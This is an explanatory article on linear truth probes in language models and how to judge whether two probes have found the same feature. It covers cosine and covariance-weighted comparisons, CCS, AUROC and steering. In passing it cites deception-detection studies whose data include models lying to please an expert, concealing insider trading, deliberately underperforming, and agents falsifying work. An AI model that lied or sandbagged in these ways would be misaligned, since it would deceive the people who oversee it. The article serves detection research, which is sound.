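# How to decide whether two truth probes have found the same feature

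## Truth probes and why their number matters

A truth probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal state as input and labels statements true or false. Researchers build truth probes because a model's text is an unreliable guide to the information inside the model. A language model learns to predict human writing, which contains common mistakes, and training on human ratings can push it toward claims that raters wrongly accept. If part of the internal state tracks whether a statement is true, a probe could read that part directly, whatever text the model produces.

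Repeated searches on a single model tend to find many truth probes with about the same accuracy. Some may detect the same feature, meaning a property of the text that the model's internal state encodes. Others may track different properties that happen to coincide on the test statements.

### What a linear probe reads

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, it computes a list of numbers called the activation. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) studied Llama-3.3-70B, where this list has 8,192 entries, so each activation is a point in a space of 8,192 dimensions.

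In models that process text from left to right, an activation can reflect only the tokens up to its own position. In "The city of Chicago is in Canada", the activations at "Chicago" can't depend on "Canada", so it matters which position a probe reads. To find a good place, Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, ran LLaMA-2-13B on a prompt ending in that false statement and replaced one activation at a time with its counterpart from a run on the true version, about Toronto. Replacements in three groups of positions and layers moved the model's answer toward "TRUE". One group was at the last token of the statement and the punctuation after it, and Marks and Tegmark trained their probes there. Other researchers average activations over many tokens. In either case, the weights of two probes are directly comparable only if both probes read the same layer and token positions and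 their activations were preprocessed the same way.

The linear probe comes from work on image networks. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted a separate linear classifier to each layer and compared these classifiers to thermometers: they take a measurement and leave the network as it was. For a true-or-false label, the probe computes one score from an activation x:

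score = w·x + b

The probe multiplies each entry of the activation x by a weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant b to get a score. A positive score means "true". The list of weights w is the probe direction. Suppose activations have two entries, w = (2, −1) and b = −1. Then the activation (3, 1) scores 6 − 1 − 1 = 4, which is "true", and (1, 2) scores 2 − 2 − 1 = −1, which is "false". The sigmoid function σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) turns a score s into a probability of "true", which is 0.98 for the first activation and 0.27 for the second.

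Doubling both w and b doubles every score and changes no label. Reversing the sign of both changes every label.

### Two ways to get a direction from labeled statements

Logistic regression starts from statements that people have labeled true or false. It adjusts w and b to make the probability of the correct labels as high as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights. It has no local optimum that is worse than the best one, so the same data and settings give essentially the same w and b each time.

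The difference of means needs no adjustment at all. With μ⁺ for the average activation on true statements and μ⁻ for the average on false ones, the direction is

w = μ⁺ − μ⁻

These two recipes can return clearly different directions from the same data because of how activations spread. The variance of a quantity is its average squared distance from its mean. The covariance of two quantities is the average product of their differences from their means, so it is positive when both tend to be high together. A covariance matrix Σ collects these values for every pair of entries in the activation. The variance of any probe's score is wᵀΣw, which is large if the activations spread widely along w and close to zero if they barely vary in that direction.

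Suppose the true and false averages differ by (1, 1), and that within each class the first entry has variance 4, the second has variance 1, and their covariance is zero. The difference of means points along (1, 1), and the class averages are 0.89 standard deviations apart in that direction. Marks and Tegmark give a corrected version for data like the training data, w = Σ⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻), which here is (0.25, 1). It gives more weight to the less noisy entry and widens the gap to 1.12 standard deviations. The two directions are 31 degrees apart, although they come from the same statements, labels and activations. Logistic regression similarly tilts its direction to avoid interference from other features, which Marks and Tegmark consider a weakness when the aim is to find the truth direction.

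An angle between two probes is therefore poor evidence, on its own, that they track different things. Real activations also vary much more in some directions than in others. Ying and colleagues estimated that their activations varied along fewer than 100 effective dimensions out of 8,192, so two probes can differ in thousands of dimensions with almost no effect on any label.

### Contrast-consistent search

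Both recipes need labels, which is their weak point if the goal is to learn something people do not already know. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which needs no labels. The debate over how many truth-like features a model holds began with CCS.

CCS turns each yes-or-no question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" (x⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (x⁻). The model processes both, and the researchers record the activation at the last token. The most obvious difference between the two activations is the final word itself. To remove it, they subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" text and the average "No" activation from every "No" text. A linear probe with a sigmoid then assigns each text a probability p of being true, and training adjusts w and b to make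 two penalties small:

L_consistency = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

L_confidence = min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

L_CCS = the average of L_consistency + L_confidence over all questions

The consistency term is small if the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe that always returned 0.5 would have no consistency penalty, so the confidence term adds a penalty of 0.25. A probe that always returned 0 would have no confidence penalty but a consistency penalty of 1. A probe with p(x⁺) = 0.9 and p(x⁻) = 0.2 has a consistency penalty of 0.01 and a confidence penalty of 0.04, for a total of 0.05. The probe's answer to the question is the average of p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), which is 0.85 here.

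Averaged over ten datasets and five models, CCS reached 71.2% accuracy. Asking the models directly, with an adjustment to balance the answers, reached 67.2%, and logistic regression with labels reached 83.7%.

This procedure cannot determine which side of the probe means "true", because "is true" and "is false" both flip under negation and a test for flipping cannot distinguish them. Reversing the signs of w and b changes every probability p to 1 − p. The pair 0.9 and 0.2 becomes 0.1 and 0.8, the consistency penalty is still 0.01, and the confidence penalty falls from 0.04 to 0.01. The reversed probe gives the opposite answer to every question and scores slightly better. This is a quirk of the formula, which lowers the confidence penalty for probabilities near 0 but not for those near 1. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) fixes this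 by taking the minimum over p(x⁺), p(x⁻), 1 − p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻). Both probes then have a total penalty of 0.02, and the paper proves that the two totals are always equal.

The sign has to be set separately. Burns and colleagues chose whichever orientation gave the higher accuracy on the test set, which uses a little label information, but they also described a method that uses none. If the probe puts two statements on opposite sides, one of them must be false, so joining them with "and" makes a false statement. The side on which the probe puts the joined statement is then the "false" side. This works only if the model represents such compound statements well.

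Choosing the better orientation also inflates a probe's measured accuracy, since the result can never fall below 50%. Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, measured this effect using untrained random directions and found an average accuracy of 75% on some easy datasets. Comparing two CCS probes requires orienting both first, because otherwise two copies of one feature can look like opposites.

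A harder problem is that the loss does not single out truth. Farquhar and colleagues proved that for any yes-or-no property of the questions, there is a probe with zero loss. It returns 1 for x⁺ and 0 for x⁻ on questions that have the property, and the reverse on the rest. This probe may not be linear, and training may not find it, so the proof does not show what CCS learns in practice. In experiments, they added a line to movie reviews stating, at random, that a character named Alice thought the review was positive or negative. On the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, the CCS probes predicted Alice's opinion accurately but the review's own sentiment poorly.

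Researchers were still studying supervised probes for truth and deception in 2026. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight earlier probes, all linear, which differ mainly in their training data. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compares logistic regression and difference-of-means probes with more elaborate designs.

### AUROC

Accuracy depends on the probe's cutoff between "true" and "false", and different recipes put their scores on different scales. Many researchers therefore report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so the constant b, which shifts every score equally, doesn't affect it. Say three true statements score 4, 2 and 1, and three false ones score 3, 0 and −1. The true statement scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs,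 so the AUROC is 7/9, or 0.78.

An AUROC of 0.5 is chance. Reversing a probe turns an AUROC of 0.78 into 0.22, so a value well below 0.5 means the probe carries information with the wrong sign. For example, Ying and colleagues trained a probe on lies told under an instruction to pretend to be dishonest, where a true statement counts as the lie. The probe scored about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements.

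Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, prefer AUROC to accuracy because no single threshold suits both logistic regression and difference-of-means scores. But a probe with a high AUROC can still perform poorly at the threshold used in practice. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for detecting falsification by AI agents reached an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of cases when the threshold was set for a 2% false-alarm rate on neutral turns, but only 18.9% when it was set for 1%.

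### Few candidates or many

The number of truth probes matters in practice because most true statements are also widely believed. "Paris is in France" is both, so it would be labeled the same way for truth and for popular belief. The labels differ on popular errors, such as the belief that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. Suppose a test set has 1,000 statements, 30 of which concern such errors. A probe that tracked popular belief perfectly would score 97%, while a probe that tracked truth with a 5% error rate would score 95%. Anyone choosing by accuracy would mistakenly pick the probe that tracks popular belief.

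Burns (2022), in *How "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" Fits*, expected this difficulty and thought it manageable. He guessed that a future model, far more knowledgeable than people, would consistently represent only a few truth-like features, perhaps "what a human would say" and what the model itself takes to be true. He thought a method like CCS could list them all, and a little more evidence would then identify the right one. He usually imagined needing one to three more bits of information, enough to choose among two to eight candidates, and doubted that ten bits, or 1,024 candidates, would be very different. To tell two candidates apart, he suggested using questions too hard for any human, on which the human feature should give probabilities near 50/50 and the model's own feature should give a confident answer.

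Farquhar and colleagues disagree about the number. A model that predicts internet text can use features that represent the beliefs of political groups, cultures, superstitions and famous people, and all of these obey the logic of negation. Burns's answer depends on the word "consistently". A model may be able to work out what Bill Gates would think of a statement, but doing so on every input would be of little use unless the prompt calls for it. Neither side gave a count of such features.

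Later experiments show at least that methods meant to find truth can find another prominent feature instead. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) used political statements with two unrelated labels, factual correctness and political leaning. Most of the methods they tried on Llama 3.1 8B picked up the leaning even when the prompt asked about the facts. This result is still compatible with Burns's guess, since two competing features are few.

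The amount of evidence needed to choose among probes depends on how many different labelings they represent. A trusted answer to one yes-or-no question can at best halve a list of candidates. If 1,024 probes all represent different labelings, choosing one takes at least ten well-chosen questions. If they are copies of two labelings, one question is enough, provided the two labelings differ on it. In the example of truth and popular belief, someone drawing statements at random would need about 33 on average to find one on which the two differ, and the statements before it would eliminate neither.

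Roger's search found twenty mutually orthogonal probes of similar accuracy, and he concluded that there are many truth-like features and that narrowing them down might be hard. He counted each new direction as a new candidate. If all twenty probes give the same answers on every question of interest, there are far fewer candidates, and the experiment doesn't rule out Burns's hope.

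## Choosing what "the same feature" should mean

Roger's twenty probes led to a dispute in 2023 about what should count as a different feature. In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, he trained 20 CCS probes one after another, requiring each probe's direction to be orthogonal to all the earlier ones. He used UnifiedQA, which has 11 billion parameters and extra training in question answering, and GPT-J, which was trained only to predict the next token. He kept only datasets on which a supervised probe reached at least 90% accuracy. With all datasets combined, accuracy fell only slightly over the 20 rounds. On UnifiedQA, the first probe scored 92% and the second 91%.

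These scores are too high to be luck. The baseline, untrained random directions, averaged 75% accuracy on some easy datasets, and Burns pointed out in a comment that going from 75% to 95% still cuts the errors to a fifth.

Roger counted many features because he took orthogonal probes to be using completely different information. Burns replied that he cared about how many were functionally different. If all twenty probes sorted statements into roughly the same true and false groups, he would treat them as equivalent. He guessed that the true and false activations form two well-separated clusters. In a space with many dimensions, many planes can separate two such clusters, and each plane gives a different probe direction.

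A toy case from the same discussion shows that this can happen. Every true statement is at the point (1, 1, …, 1) in 20 dimensions, and every false one is at (−1, −1, …, −1). A probe that reads any single coordinate labels every statement correctly, so there are 20 mutually orthogonal probes that give the same labels. Roger offered this example himself, after another commenter, Alex Mennen, described a noisier version.

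Orthogonal directions can therefore carry the same information. In the toy case, the first two coordinates are orthogonal and perfectly correlated. Two directions w and v are orthogonal if w·v = 0, but their scores are uncorrelated if wᵀΣv = 0, where Σ is again the covariance matrix. Burns's original plan, in *How "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" Fits*, was to look for a new feature "decorrelated" with the first, which is a different requirement from orthogonality.

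Roger also noted that linear combinations of his probes are often good candidates once their size and constant are adjusted, and having more candidates would increase the evidence needed to choose among them. He had run this test on older code and left the results out of the post. Whether the combinations matter again depends on what counts as different. If two probes give a statement scores with the same sign, the sum has that sign too, so adding the probes creates a new direction but keeps every answer on which they agree.

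### Four criteria and a worked example

Suppose an activation has three coordinates. Coordinates 1 and 2 are each +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. Coordinate 3 tracks popular opinion. It is +1 if most people believe the statement and −1 if they don't, and it matches the other two coordinates on 95% of inputs. The model's output depends only on coordinate 2, and is "true" if that coordinate is positive. Probe 1 reads only coordinate 1, with w = (1, 0, 0) and b = 0. Probes 2 and 3 read coordinates 2 and 3 in the same way.

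| Criterion | Two probes are the same if | Groups in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Same direction | their weight vectors are parallel | {1}, {2}, {3} |
| Same labeling | they give the same answers on a stated set of inputs | {1, 2}, {3} |
| Same information | erasing either probe's label leaves no linear probe able to recover the other's | {1, 2}, {3} |
| Same causal effect | adding or removing either direction changes the output in the same way | {2}, {1, 3} |

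**Same direction.** By this criterion, the three probes in the example have found three different features, because every pair has a cosine of zero. The criterion is useful for checking whether a repeated training run returned the same probe. Nearly parallel directions are usually interchangeable. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) compared two directions in Gemma-2-9B, fitted on different sets of contexts. At two layers where their cosine exceeded 0.98, they had similar effects on how often the model answered truthfully. At layer 32, where the directions had diverged, one moved the rate of truthful answers from 0.16 to 0.93 and the other only from 0.37 to 0.52.

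We can infer much less from a large angle. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) distinguishes the vector along which a model stores a feature from the vector a probe uses to read it. The paper proves that the two can be nearly orthogonal for a single feature, while the vectors for different features are highly correlated. Accurate reading only requires each probe to be nearly orthogonal to the storage vectors of the other features.

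The angle between two probes also depends on the coordinates. We can rewrite an activation (x₁, x₂) as (x₁, x₁ + x₂) without losing information. A probe for x₁ still has weights (1, 0), but the weights of a probe for x₂ change from (0, 1) to (−1, 1). Both probes give the same scores as before on every input, but their cosine changes from 0 to −0.71. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that researchers should therefore state which changes of coordinates they regard as harmless before drawing conclusions from a cosine.

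**Same labeling.** Probes 1 and 2 agree on every input, so by this criterion they have found the same feature. Probe 3 has found a second feature, because it disagrees with them on 5% of inputs, all of them popular errors or unpopular truths. This criterion suits anyone who wants to choose a set of answers to trust.

The stated inputs are part of the criterion. On a test set where popular opinion is always right, all three probes agree and count as one feature. Someone who wants to monitor a model in use needs a test set that resembles that use, and must keep the probe's weights fixed. Training a fresh probe on the new inputs only tests whether the information is available there. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, a refitted probe reached perfect accuracy on a new task in all three versions of Gemma tested, but this doesn't show that the original probe would have worked.

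The **same information** criterion suits someone who wants to remove information from a model, or to know whether a second monitor adds anything to the first. In the example, deleting coordinate 1 achieves little because truth can still be read from coordinate 2. Erasing the truth label means removing every linear trace of it, including the part of coordinate 3 that varies with truth. This leaves nothing for probes 1 and 2 to detect. Coordinate 3 still holds some information about popular opinion, from the inputs on which opinion and truth differ, so probe 3 counts as separate.

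Deleting a direction also differs from erasing a label in real models. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) deleted the direction a probe had found, and a refitted probe recovered the original accuracy in every case tested. Roger's twenty rounds fit this pattern, although his new probes fell to chance accuracy when he removed the difference of means instead.

**Same causal effect.** Adding 2 to coordinate 2 turns −1 into +1 and changes the model's answer from "false" to "true". The same change to coordinate 1 or 3 has no effect. This criterion therefore groups probes 1 and 3 together, even though they disagree on 5% of inputs, and separates them from probe 2. It is the right criterion for steering.

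Geometry explains why a good probe may be a poor steering direction. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, point out that a classifier needs the direction perpendicular to the boundary between true and false, while an intervention needs the direction from a statement's activation to its negation's. These directions are the same if the model represents other features at right angles to truth, but can differ otherwise. Yao and colleagues make a related point about coordinates. In the rewriting above, the probe for x₁ keeps the weights (1, 0), but the change that raises x₁ by one becomes (1, 1), because x₁ now appears in both entries.

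*How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) found that the direction that best separates two outcomes can be much less effective than another at steering the model between them. The study tested whether Llama-3.1-8B follows the system prompt or the user when the two conflict. On a set of four conflicts, the covariance-corrected difference of means separated the two outcomes best, but adding it raised compliance with the system prompt only from 13.2% to 15.6% of coherent responses. Adding the average of four logistic regression directions, one for each conflict, raised compliance to 53.0%.

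The same experiments show why low cosines are hard to interpret. Directions from three recipes all predicted the same outcome, but the absolute cosines between them, averaged over layers, were 0.02, 0.07 and 0.30. The three directions could represent one feature. But the weakest probe, a plain difference of means, may have learned little more than which instructions and prompt styles were involved, in which case it found a different feature from the others. Its best accuracy was 81%, compared with 92% and 97% for the other two, at different layers, and a classifier given only which instructions and prompt styles were involved reached 80%.

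Some directions, like probe 1, carry a label that the model does not use. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) examined directions that predict when a model will give up its answer. One direction had a probe score of 0.632, significantly better than chance, but removing it had no effect on behavior. Removing another, with a score of 0.778, reduced the share of changed answers by 4.8 percentage points.

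Closeness to a probe direction is also an unreliable guide to causal importance. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), removing a truth probe's direction from a model changed the model's behavior on 18.1% of statements. The experiment then used a sparse autoencoder to split activations into thousands of simpler components. Removing the 16 components most aligned with the probe changed behavior on 6.8% of statements, while removing 16 that were both aligned with the probe and influential on the output changed it on 12.1%.

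Different directions can also have the same effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, call two steering vectors equivalent if they produce identical outputs for every prompt and every steering strength. For small changes, adding a vector v shifts the output by approximately Jv, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the activation. If Jv₀ = 0 for some nonzero v₀, adding any multiple of v₀ to v leaves this shift unchanged, so infinitely many vectors are equivalent to v. They compared a difference of means with the direction of greatest variance for five traits in two models. The cosines ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the differences in output were small. Two vectors that barely affect the output would also give this result, so the comparison is informative only where each vector clearly changes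 the output relative to no steering.

Whether two vectors count as the same feature can also depend on how strongly they are applied. *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors* reports more than 800 mutually orthogonal vectors that reproduce the effect of an original vector, which made a small chat model respond in code. These vectors were much longer than the original, and some lost the effect when shortened to its length, so those count as copies at their own lengths but not at equal lengths. The average of the first 20 also failed to produce code, but it may have been too short, since the average of 20 orthogonal vectors of equal length is only 22% as long as each one.

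### Fixing the criterion before measuring

Someone who runs all four comparisons before choosing a criterion can justify almost any count. In the example, they could report three features, two, or, if the test set has no popular errors, one. Choosing the tolerance afterward gives them the same freedom. Real probes rarely match exactly, so a labeling criterion needs a minimum agreement rate, and a minimum of 90% would count popular opinion and truth as the same feature.

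*Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) trained probes for six properties that it groups under metacognition. The average absolute cosine between probes was below 0.06 in all five models, which the study took as confirmation of "structural independence". But when it compared the raw differences of means for the same properties, a single component explained 68–97% of their variance. The study attributes this component to a shared signal that the prompt had been modified. Whether to count six features or mostly one therefore depends on how "the same feature" is defined, and the measurements can't determine that definition.

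*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) recommends stating in advance what quantity a study aims to measure and which hypotheses its evidence cannot distinguish. It gives the analogy of two iron filings, one of them magnetized, that look and weigh the same. Only a magnet reveals the difference. Similarly, Probes 1 and 2 cannot be distinguished by comparing their answers, but an intervention does distinguish them.

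The purpose determines the criterion, but researchers still need to write down a few details before comparing the probes. For labeling, these are the inputs and how much disagreement is tolerable. For erasure, they are the label to remove and the kind of probe that must fail afterward. For a causal comparison, they are the output to measure and the steering strengths.

### Many directions or many features

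Roger's side has a good argument for caution. Two probes with accuracies of 92% and 91% could disagree on anywhere from 1% to 17% of questions. CCS was meant to answer questions that people can't check, and agreement on questions they can check is limited evidence about those. Merging twenty probes too early could discard the one that was right.

Later work gives this side some support. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) found nearly orthogonal truth directions for different tasks, and gives this as the reason probes trained on one skill fail on others. As the toy case shows, orthogonality alone would not cause such failures. The failures are better evidence, because a probe that works on one task and fails on another has a different labeling from one that works on both. Schouten and Bloem trained CCS from 30 random starting points on each of several datasets. Accuracy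 averaged 99% with almost no variation on statements about cities, but 71% with a standard deviation of 14 points on SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. The SNLI probes therefore cannot all have had the same labeling, but this shows that some searches failed and doesn't show that equally accurate probes disagree.

The argument for Burns's side starts from his purpose, which was to find correct answers. A search that requires only orthogonality can return the same answers many times, as it does in the toy case.

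Burns's criterion is the right one for choosing a labeling, and Roger's experiment does not show whether there are many features by that criterion or only one. The post reports how accurate each probe was but not how often any two gave the same answer, and Burns said he still wanted to know whether their predictions differed in a meaningful way.

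## Comparing the directions: cosine similarity and its covariance-weighted form

The angle between two weight vectors is the cheapest thing to measure about a pair of truth probes, because it needs no new statements and no further runs of the model. The cosine similarity of w and v is

cos(w, v) = w·v / (‖w‖ ‖v‖)

where ‖w‖ is the length of w, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. The constant b doesn't affect it, and neither does the length of either vector.

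### Chance and the same-label baseline

In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any two random directions are close to orthogonal. Their cosine averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√d in d dimensions, which is 0.031 for d = 1,024 and 0.016 for d = 4,096. For random vectors whose entries are all ±1/√d, Garg and colleagues show that the chance of an absolute cosine above μ is at most 2e^(−dμ²/2). With d = 4,096 and μ = 0.1, this is less than three in a billion.

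A cosine of 0.4 in 4,096 dimensions is therefore about 26 standard deviations above the average for random directions, which shows only that the probes have something in common. The two directions are still 66 degrees apart, so they are far from identical.

Random directions are also an easy baseline to beat. Activations vary mostly along a small number of directions, and a difference of means tends to lie in the space they span, whatever the label. If two such vectors pointed at random within a 100-dimensional space, their cosine would have a standard deviation of 0.1, so a cosine of 0.2 would be unremarkable even in a model with 4,096-dimensional activations.

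It is more useful to compare probes for the same label, fitted to different samples of the same data. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) compares ten logistic regression probes for toxic comments, each fitted to its own 500 examples, and reports an average cosine of only 0.25. The paper concludes that the probes learned substantially different decision boundaries and are less likely to fail on the same inputs, but sampling noise could also produce this number. If each weight vector is the sum of a shared part and independent noise, a cosine of 0.25 means that the noise has three times the squared length of the shared part. The probes would still give nearly the same scores if the noise lay along directions in which activations barely vary.

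This baseline can change how we read a comparison between labels. Suppose two probes for task A have a cosine of 0.25, as do two probes for task B, and an A probe and a B probe have a cosine of 0.2. Dividing 0.2 by √(0.25 × 0.25) gives 0.8, an estimate of the cosine between the part the A probes share and the part the B probes share. Statisticians call this a correction for attenuation, and it assumes that the noise in the A probes is independent of the noise in the B probes.

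### How the angle misleads in both directions

Suppose an activation has two uncorrelated entries with variances 100 and 1, and two probes have weights (1, 3) and (1, −3). The probes mostly rank inputs the same way, even though their cosine of (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8 suggests that they give nearly opposite answers. The first entry contributes 100 to the variance of each score, and the second contributes only 9. Each score therefore has variance 109, and the covariance of the two scores is 100 − 9 = 91, so their correlation is 91/109, or about 0.83.

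Now suppose the variances are 1 and 100, and the weights are (1, 0) and (1, 0.3). The cosine is 1/√1.09, or 0.96. The small second weight multiplies an entry with a large variance, so it contributes 9 of the 10 units of variance in the second probe's score. The correlation between the scores is 1/√10, or 0.32, so the two probes often disagree despite their high cosine and should not be merged because of it.

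### The covariance-weighted cosine

The correction is to weight each direction by how much activations vary along it:

cos_Σ(w, v) = wᵀΣv / (√(wᵀΣw) √(vᵀΣv))

Ying and colleagues call this the Mahalanobis cosine similarity. It equals the correlation between the two probes' scores. If μ is the average activation, a score w·x + b differs from its average by w·(x − μ), because b cancels. The covariance of the two scores is therefore the average product of w·(x − μ) and v·(x − μ). Since w and v are fixed, we can move them outside the average, which leaves wᵀΣv. The variances are wᵀΣw and vᵀΣv, as in the first section. Dividing the covariance by the square roots of both variances gives the correlation.

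The covariance-weighted cosine therefore compares the probes' predictions, though it looks like a comparison of directions. We can compute it by running both probes on the same inputs and correlating their scores. This avoids building Σ, which has 67 million entries for a model with 8,192-entry activations. With 500 inputs and a correlation of 0.83, the standard error is only about 0.014.

The covariance-weighted version also solves the coordinate problem from the previous section. Expressing the activations in different coordinates can change the plain cosine, but it doesn't change either probe's scores, so the correlation between the scores stays the same.

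In the three-coordinate example from the previous section, probes 1 and 2 have a plain cosine of 0 and a weighted cosine of 1. The weighted cosine correctly identifies them as copies by the labeling criterion. Probe 3 reads popular opinion, which matches truth on 95% of inputs. If true and false statements are equally common, and so are popular and unpopular ones, its weighted cosine with probe 1 is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. Two probes can therefore have a weighted cosine of 0.9 even when one reads truth and the other reads popular opinion.

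Any two accurate probes correlate because both track the label. Suppose that, for each of two probes, the average scores for true and false statements are four within-class standard deviations apart. With normally distributed scores and equal classes, each probe is 97.7% accurate. The gap between the classes contributes 4 units of variance to each score, and the spread within the classes contributes 1. If the two probes' scores are uncorrelated within each class, the weighted cosine is still 4/5 = 0.8. Using the within-class covariance in place of the total covariance Σ removes the effect of the shared label and gives 0. The within-class figure is often more informative for deciding whether two probes are copies.

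The weighted cosine also depends on the inputs used to compute Σ. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes for Llama-3.1-8B on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". In layers 4 to 10, these probes separated true from false statements of this kind almost perfectly, but had an AUROC near 0 on negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". The scores of a probe for truth in general would therefore correlate positively with these probes' scores on the first kind of statement and negatively on the second. On a mixture of the two, the weighted cosine could take almost any value, depending on the proportions.

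### One truth direction or one for each task

Two research groups disagreed about what low cosines show. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) had language models answer questions from seven datasets: three on factual recall, two of arithmetic word problems, one on biology and one on reading comprehension. Another language model marked each answer right or wrong. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression probe for each dataset to predict whether an answer was right from the activation at the end of it.

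For Qwen 2.5 7B, most cosines between these probes were below 0.5. The probes for TriviaQA and Natural Questions, two of the factual datasets, had a cosine above 0.7 and worked well on each other's questions. Across all pairs, the correlation between cosine and transfer was 0.59, so a linear fit on cosine accounts for 35% of the variation in transfer (R² = 0.35). Azizian and colleagues concluded that models have several geometries of truth, which are "irreconcilable and highly task-dependent".

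As in the previous section, the failures to transfer are good evidence of different labelings, but the geometric arguments are weaker. Qwen's activations have 3,584 entries, so a cosine of 0.5 is 30 standard deviations above the average for random directions, which is too large to call "near-orthogonal". Azizian and colleagues also fitted sparse probes, which use a penalty that sets most weights to zero, and found that probes for different tasks mostly used different entries, with an overlap below 15% for most pairs. But if several entries carry the same information, a sparse probe tends to use only one of them, so two probes for the same feature can have no entries in common.

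They also found that adding up the seven weight vectors worked about as well as training one probe on all seven datasets. They reasoned that overlapping directions would have interfered with one another, but adding seven copies of one direction gives the same direction and leaves its ranking of answers unchanged.

Ying and colleagues reached a different conclusion from ten datasets and Llama-3.3-70B. Five datasets contain simple true and false claims:

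- definitional, such as "A triangle has three sides"
- empirical, such as the boiling point of water
- logical, such as inferences from "if A then B"
- fictional, such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor"
- ethical, covering judgments about everyday actions

Two more datasets test unusual lies. For sycophantic lying, the researchers recorded the model's answer to a science or mathematics question. They then asked again, adding a message from a supposed expert who preferred a different answer, and kept the cases where the model switched to agree. The other dataset contains the lies from the first section, which the model told when instructed to pretend to be dishonest. The last three datasets come from earlier tests of deception, in which a model conceals insider trading, deliberately underperforms or lies while playing a role.

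They trained a logistic regression probe on each dataset, using layer 33 activations averaged over the response, and tested every probe on every dataset. Probes for the five simple kinds of truth transferred well to one another but scored an AUROC of only about 0.55 on the two unusual kinds of lie. The plain cosine predicted transfer with an R² of 0.56, and the weighted cosine with an R² of 0.98. The probe trained on definitional truth had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical truth, although its plain cosine with the empirical truth probe was near zero.

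That last result undermines the claim that a low plain cosine causes poor transfer. Ying and colleagues argue that the modest correlation found by Azizian and colleagues comes from using a poor measure. They propose instead that truth directions form a spectrum, from ones that work across all domains to ones that work in a single domain. As evidence, they report that a probe trained on all the datasets together worked well on all of them. They also report erasure and steering experiments, which address the question more directly than cosines do.

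A successful joint probe is compatible with both views. Suppose truth in task A appears only in coordinate 1, truth in task B appears only in coordinate 2, and each coordinate is zero during the other task. The probes (1, 0) and (0, 1) each fail on the other task, but their sum, (1, 1), works on both. This general direction is only a combination of two specific ones. Ying and colleagues consider this possibility. The joint probe of Azizian and colleagues performed only slightly worse than the separate ones, which fits the same pattern.

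The two studies also used different labels. Poulis and colleagues distinguish the truth of a statement in the input from the correctness of a model's own answer, and say that Azizian and colleagues studied the second. A probe for correct answers could rely on signs that a question is easy, and those signs may not carry over from trivia to arithmetic. So both results can be right, and neither R² is enough to determine how many truth features a model has.

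### How much of the 0.98 follows from the definition

An R² of 0.98 looks like a striking discovery about language models, but Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, showed that most of it is mathematics. Take a probe from one task and apply it to a new task with equal numbers of true and false items. Let s be the gap between the average scores of the two classes, divided by the standard deviation of the scores within a class. If the scores in each class are normally distributed, then

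AUROC = Φ(s/√2)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t.

The weighted cosine compares this probe with a reference probe trained on the new task. Let z be the gap that the best possible linear probe achieves there, in the same units as s. If the reference is that best probe, the weighted cosine is

cos_Σ = (s/z) √((1 + z²/4) / (1 + s²/4))

When z is large, this approaches s/√(4 + s²). Both the AUROC and the weighted cosine are then determined by s alone:

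| s | Weighted cosine | AUROC | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.45 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The last column is 0.5 plus 0.564 times the weighted cosine, where 0.564 is 1/√π, the slope the theory predicts at s = 0. Both quantities level off at similar rates as s grows, so plotting one against the other gives an almost straight line.

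If the reference probe separates its own classes almost perfectly, its score is practically the true label. The weighted cosine is then the correlation between the first probe's score and the true label, which equals s/√(4 + s²). AUROC also measures how well the first probe's score tracks the label, so the plot behind the 0.98 compares two measures of the same thing.

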